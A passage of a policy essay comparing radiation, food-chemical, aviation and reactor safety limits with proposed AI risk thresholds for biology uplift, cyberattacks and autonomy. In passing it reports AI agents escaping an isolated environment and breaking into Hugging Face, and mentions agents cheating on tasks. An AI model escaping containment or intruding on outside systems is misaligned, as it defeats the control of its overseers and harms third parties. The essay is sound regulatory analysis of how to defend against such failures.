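| Radiation | Sievert | Cancer deaths | Bomb survivors, nuclear workers | Many | Straight line down to zero | Decades | Yes, except at the lowest doses |
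| Food chemicals | Milligram per kg of body weight per day | Organ damage, tumours, cell changes | Mostly rats and mice | Several | From animals to people, and from high doses to low | Decades | New animal studies, rarely people |
| Biology uplift | Access to an AI model | Completed laboratory tasks, forecast deaths | One trial of 153 novices, smaller studies, forecasts | Usually one, against none | From laboratory tasks to epidemics | Months | Yes for laboratory tasks, hardly for epidemics |
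| Cyber | Benchmark score | Dollars lost | Crime surveys, expert estimates | Five, all hypothetical | From test puzzles to real attacks | Months | Only if losses change a lot |
| Autonomy | Time horizon | None agreed | Tests of AI agents, incident reports | Many models, no harm measured at any | From task length to loss of control | Months | Not until companies publish numbers of runs |

Both the older limits and the AI estimates combine measurement with expert judgement. EFSA's limit for bisphenol A, for example, drew partly on expert opinion. They differ in how much the judgement has to cover. For radiation, experts have to judge the effects of doses below about 100 mGy, while for AI they have to judge most of the steps between a test result and the damage.

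The largest difference is how long a finding stays true. A gray of radiation had the same effect on a cell throughout the decades that INWORKS covered, whereas the best AI models changed even during Active Site's eight-week trial. METR's estimate of the best time horizon rose about fivefold in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even a study of an unchanged model would slowly go out of date, because users get more practice and defenders patch their software.

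Some of the later steps change much more slowly. A new model does not alter how deadly influenza is, and it probably has little immediate effect on how many people want to start an epidemic. Researchers don't have to redo their work on those questions with each release, so slow, careful studies are better suited to them, and quick tests are better suited to the steps that involve the model itself.

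In toxicological terms, a new AI model is closer to a new substance than to a higher dose of an old one. A regulator could still treat AI models as a family, as the EU did when it banned other bisphenols along with bisphenol A. If a model helps novices make a virus, its more capable successor probably will too. But finding that a model doesn't help them is only weak evidence that its successor won't.

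Radiation also harms the person who receives it, whereas an AI model helps its user, who may then harm someone else. On the linear model, halving everyone's radiation dose roughly halves the expected cancers, but cutting the number of people who can use an AI model by half might prevent nearly all of the harm or none of it, depending on whether the few who want to hurt others keep their access.

### The argument for waiting

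These differences suggest an argument that it is too early to set limits on AI:

1. An expert body can defend a limit only if it has a quantified relation between exposure and harm.
2. Nobody has such a relation for AI.
3. So expert bodies cannot yet set limits on AI that they could defend.

Defending a limit here means giving reasons, which outsiders can check, for not setting it much higher or lower. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The tolerance dose of the 1930s shows that committees can set limits without a curve, but it was far too high, so it is a poor argument for doing so. Aviation and nuclear power are better tests of the first premise.

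### One failure in a billion flight-hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants any failure that would cause a catastrophe to happen no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. Checking that all the possible system failures together stayed below one in 10 million proved impractical. The officials therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

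1 in 1 million × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

The calculation uses an approximate accident rate, a rough share and a round number, but no dose-response curve. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

The target applies to each type of failure separately. Suppose 2,000 aircraft of one design each fly 50,000 hours, or 100 million hours in all. A type of failure exactly at the target would have about a one-in-ten chance of ever happening in that fleet. If the design had 100 such types of failure, the fleet would have about ten accidents on average. The FAA therefore warns that its numbers are not accident-rate goals.

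No manufacturer can test for a failure this rare, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead draw a fault tree, which starts with the catastrophe and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Take an imaginary aircraft that can fly as long as one of its three hydraulic systems works. Engineers run 100 pumps for 10,000 hours each and count about 100 breakdowns, or one per 10,000 hours. If breakdowns are independent, the chance of losing all three systems in the same hour is

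1/10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1 trillion

This is a thousand times better than the target, and every number in the calculation comes from counting. But if a maintenance mistake disables all three systems once in 10 million hours, the aircraft misses the target by a factor of 100, however good the pumps are. The assumption that the systems fail independently therefore matters more than the precision of the component data.

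The FAA doesn't rely on the arithmetic alone. It acknowledges that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, and it may accept a calculated probability three times the target. It also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe, and it counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

The FAA doesn't use probabilities for escape slides and emergency lighting. Too many things affect an evacuation for anyone to calculate the chance that it fails, so the agency requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

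### Accident goals for reactors

American regulators licensed nuclear plants for years before anyone could calculate how likely a serious accident was. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, no method existed until 1975. Regulators relied on pessimistic assumptions about accidents and several layers of protection. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, advisers pressed the commission to say how safe a reactor should be, and in 1986 it adopted two numerical objectives.

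For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should not add more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer. In later guidance, these limits become about 5 in 10 million for sudden death and 2 in a million for cancer, both per year. The 0.1 per cent is a judgement about what neighbours should have to accept, and many in the industry had asked for 1 per cent.

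In practice, the commission uses two guidelines that are closer to what engineers can calculate. Severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000. A fleet of 100 reactors exactly at the first guideline would average one damaged core per century. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares four industries with AI, France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter.

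Engineers estimate these frequencies with fault trees and event trees, and the results can be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Watts Bar's estimated likelihood of an accident was about 13 times Sequoyah's, until recalculation reduced the ratio to two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric had been much less reliable in use than in the risk assessments. In 1987 the commission's own advisers attributed such problems to a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". They still thought that regulators would make more consistent decisions with the goals than without them.

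### How much of the first premise survives

Aviation shows that a regulator can set a limit without a dose-response curve. Nuclear power is a less clear case, because the cancer objective depends on one. At the commission's usual risk estimate of 5 per cent per sievert, an annual risk of 2 in a million corresponds to an average dose of 0.04 mSv a year, with rare large doses weighted by their probability. Reactor engineers needed fault trees to estimate the chance of an accident and data on the bomb survivors to estimate its consequences.

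A fault tree is also a quantified relation, since it connects a pump's failure rate to the chance of a crash. A defender of the first premise could therefore accept both examples and say that AI needs something equally good. The escape slides and the reactors licensed before 1975 are better counterexamples. Regulators could explain why they required each protection, and outsiders could check whether a plant had it, but the regulators could not say how much risk remained. So the first premise is false for rules about safeguards, though it seems true for any limit said to keep risk below a particular number.

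### Would fault trees work for AI?

Engineers can count broken pumps because pumps are separate parts that fail in familiar ways. An AI model has no comparable parts, and Koessler and colleagues note that researchers don't understand well why these systems fail. It is also harder to establish that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a developer has two filters that each stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, one request in 10,000 gets past both. If both filters are built on the same model and miss the same requests, one in 100 gets past both, and an attacker will look for those requests.

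The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events its analysis covers and does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to pilots' mistakes. Misuse of AI consists almost entirely of deliberate acts, so aviation's numbers are least helpful for threat models in which a person uses AI to cause harm.

Aircraft software is a closer parallel. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and it relies on what it calls development assurance. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and verify that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction would be worse. A developer cannot do this for an AI model, because it trains the model first and finds out afterwards what the model can do. The developer could do this for the ordinary software around the model, such as the isolated environment that OpenAI's agents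 escaped before they broke into Hugging Face. Even without probabilities, a fault tree of that environment might have been useful as a list of the ways an agent could escape.

At a workshop that the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD organised during the 2025 AI Action Summit, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed such comparisons with AI developers and officials. The OECD's account puts this discussion under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants warned that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in so many ways that the harm is hard to estimate. Others objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

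The history of reactor regulation partly supports that objection. In 1967 a British engineer, F. R. Farmer, proposed a limit on the frequency of accidents, eight years before anyone had a method for checking it. But these early numbers were only proposals. The commission did not adopt goals until 1983, and it kept them out of licensing decisions during a two-year trial. Reactors also had pumps and valves that engineers had used elsewhere for decades. The precedent is a good reason to start proposing numbers for AI, but a weaker reason to enforce them straight away.

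Waiting also has risks. Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries got their safety frameworks only after a disaster. One of their examples is American dams, for which Congress passed a safety law in 1978 after a series of failures.

### Is there really no relation for AI?

The second premise is true if it means that nobody has connected a measured AI ability to a measured harm, but researchers have taken useful measurements. They have measured novices' laboratory success with AI, yearly losses to cybercrime and how often autonomous agents cheat, though none of these covers the whole route from ability to harm. Participants at the OECD workshop warned against applying the same standard to every domain, because cybercrime is an established problem and autonomy risks are newer.

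A partial dose-response relation can sometimes rule out higher levels of risk. In Active Site's trial, the upper end of a rough interval for the gain in novice success from AI was about 7 percentage points. The slopes worked out earlier from models and surveys range from 0.02 to 0.09 points of annual epidemic risk per point of novice success. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of at most 0.14 to 0.63 points a year from the AI models of mid-2025. This bound is crude because the tasks were easier than making a real virus and all the slopes are judgements. It is also far too high to be reassuring, but each input can be disputed separately.

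Relative estimates held up better than totals in both the biological and the cyber models, which is a reason to limit the relative increase instead. But if a regulator allowed each release to raise novices' success by up to 10 per cent over the best model already available, eight releases could more than double success (1.1^8 ≈ 2.1) without any developer breaking the rule. Measuring every release against a fixed baseline would prevent this gradual climb. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

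They also point out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. They therefore want limits on added risk set in absolute terms, which again requires a total.

### Estimates that inform a line without deciding it

In Koessler and colleagues' compromise, a company's risk estimates "inform, but not determine" where it sets its capability thresholds, because nobody can yet make such estimates reliably. They say expert judgement and general principles of safe design should count as well.

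Righetti's model of biological attacks illustrates what this would involve. Suppose a government decided that AI may add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker. With his inputs, each additional percentage point of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza raises that chance by about 0.04 percentage points, if nothing else changes. The capability threshold would be a 2.5-percentage-point increase in the share of these graduates who can make influenza. But that figure depends heavily on how willing people are to attack, as the table shows for the two ends of his range.

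| Willingness to attack | Extra graduates able to make the virus before the added risk reaches 0.1 points |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the central estimate | 25 percentage points |
| Central estimate | 2.5 percentage points |
| Ten times the central estimate | 0.25 percentage points |

No expert body could defend a threshold of 2.5 points over 1 or 6 on this evidence. It could still reject 40, which would exceed the government's limit even if very few people wanted to attack. It could also reject 0.25 as impractical, because a trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect a change that small. The body would have to choose among the remaining thresholds on other grounds.

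The government's 0.1 would be no easier to justify. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Righetti's central estimate of the added epidemic risk, 0.85 percentage points, is 8,500 times the highest of these frequencies, and would still exceed it if it were a thousand times smaller. But such limits may cover a single site or activity, while his estimate covers the whole world. Ten thousand sites, each with a one-in-a-million risk, would together have a risk of about 1 per cent a year, close to his figure.

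Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a risk threshold despite these difficulties. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable. Expressing limits for different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, also makes it easier to see whether a company is spending too much on one danger and too little on another.

The threshold would also give the company a reason to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty makes easy. One remedy they suggest is to have different assessors estimate the separate stages of an attack, so that nobody can manipulate the total. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

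The word "inform" could still become an excuse to ignore an inconvenient estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that crosses a risk threshold could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The NRC's approach to nuclear plants is firmer. It does not close a plant merely because the estimated frequency of core damage is above the guideline, but it expects the owner to propose only changes that lower the estimate or leave it the same. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer whose estimated risk is above the threshold keep its existing model on the market, but refuse any release that would add to the risk.

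### What an expert body could defend now

An expert body could start by setting rules for the tests, which it can defend without knowing how many people would die. It could specify the tasks, how hard testers must try to get the best out of a model, and which older model every trial must include for comparison. It could also fix the statistical rule in advance, for example by requiring a developer to show with 95 per cent confidence that its model does not double novices' success rate. Active Site's result would fail that test, even though the AI group did slightly worse than the internet group, because the confidence interval extends to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. With about 750 people in each group and the same ratio, the interval would end near 1.2 and the model would pass. The choice of doubling would still be a judgement, but everyone would know what counted as evidence.

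Provisional limits have good precedents. During the two-year trial of its 1983 goals, the NRC checked whether they would have changed several decisions it had already made. A body setting AI limits could do this much faster by applying a proposed limit to models that are already public. It would learn which models the limit would have held back, and whether anyone can now point to harm that holding them back would have prevented.

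Such limits would need a review date, because provisional numbers tend to last. EFSA's "temporary" limit for bisphenol A stayed in place from 2015 to 2023, and the aviation target has lasted since Concorde. For AI, a year may be too long to wait. The body could instead tie the review to an event, such as a model first reaching a chosen score. It would also have to say what happens if the review is late. If the limit lapsed, developers would have a reason to delay the review, so it would be safer to keep the old limit in force until the body replaces it.

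The body could also state its margins and give a reason for each. The EU's code of practice already requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model, tests that understate its ability, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. The body might double the measured uplift because users will find better ways to prompt the model, then multiply by 1.5 to allow for tools released later. Those multipliers would be conventions, like the hundredfold margin for food additives, but researchers could replace them one at a time as they got measurements. For novel systems, the FAA similarly lets a manufacturer without enough data build in extra caution, then use experience in service to justify relaxing it.

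Some rules would not need a number. An AI counterpart to the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would require that no single jailbreak, stolen password or faulty filter be enough to let an attacker get dangerous help or an agent escape. As in aviation, the developer would have to show that its safeguards are independent. This seems to be the most defensible rule for autonomous agents, for which there is no agreed harm that an expert body could put in a limit.

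### The danger of false authority

The main objection is that an expert body would give weak numbers more authority than they deserve. People recognise a company's threshold as its own, but they may take an official one to mean that science has found where danger begins. Participants at the OECD workshop warned that putting a probability on a limit can hide the value judgements in it. Ziosi and colleagues add that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. They have a similar worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to release, because no such argument can rule out dangers nobody has thought of.

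Experience with older limits suggests that the worry is justified. EPA had to warn against reading too much into its reference doses, which rested on far better data. The mistake could be worse with AI, because a developer whose model fell just below an official line might drop safeguards it would otherwise have kept, and the line would then have increased the risk.

But the alternative is that developers keep setting and applying most of the thresholds themselves. In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies define the acceptable risk and companies have to show that they meet it. They contrast this with AI, where companies mostly govern themselves. Even the newer European and Californian rules let companies decide where to set their thresholds. An official threshold with published reasons would at least be easier to challenge than one that a company can rewrite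 when it gets close to crossing it.

The objection is a better guide to how such a body should present its work. The body could publish the test protocol and the range of risk estimates, and leave the acceptable level of risk to a government, which Koessler and colleagues consider the most legitimate decision-maker. It could say that a model below the limit has passed a particular test, and avoid the word "safe". It should also set no numerical limit where it has no basis for one. If it published a number for loss of control just to cover every threat, critics could fairly use that number to discredit the better-supported ones for biology and cyberattacks.
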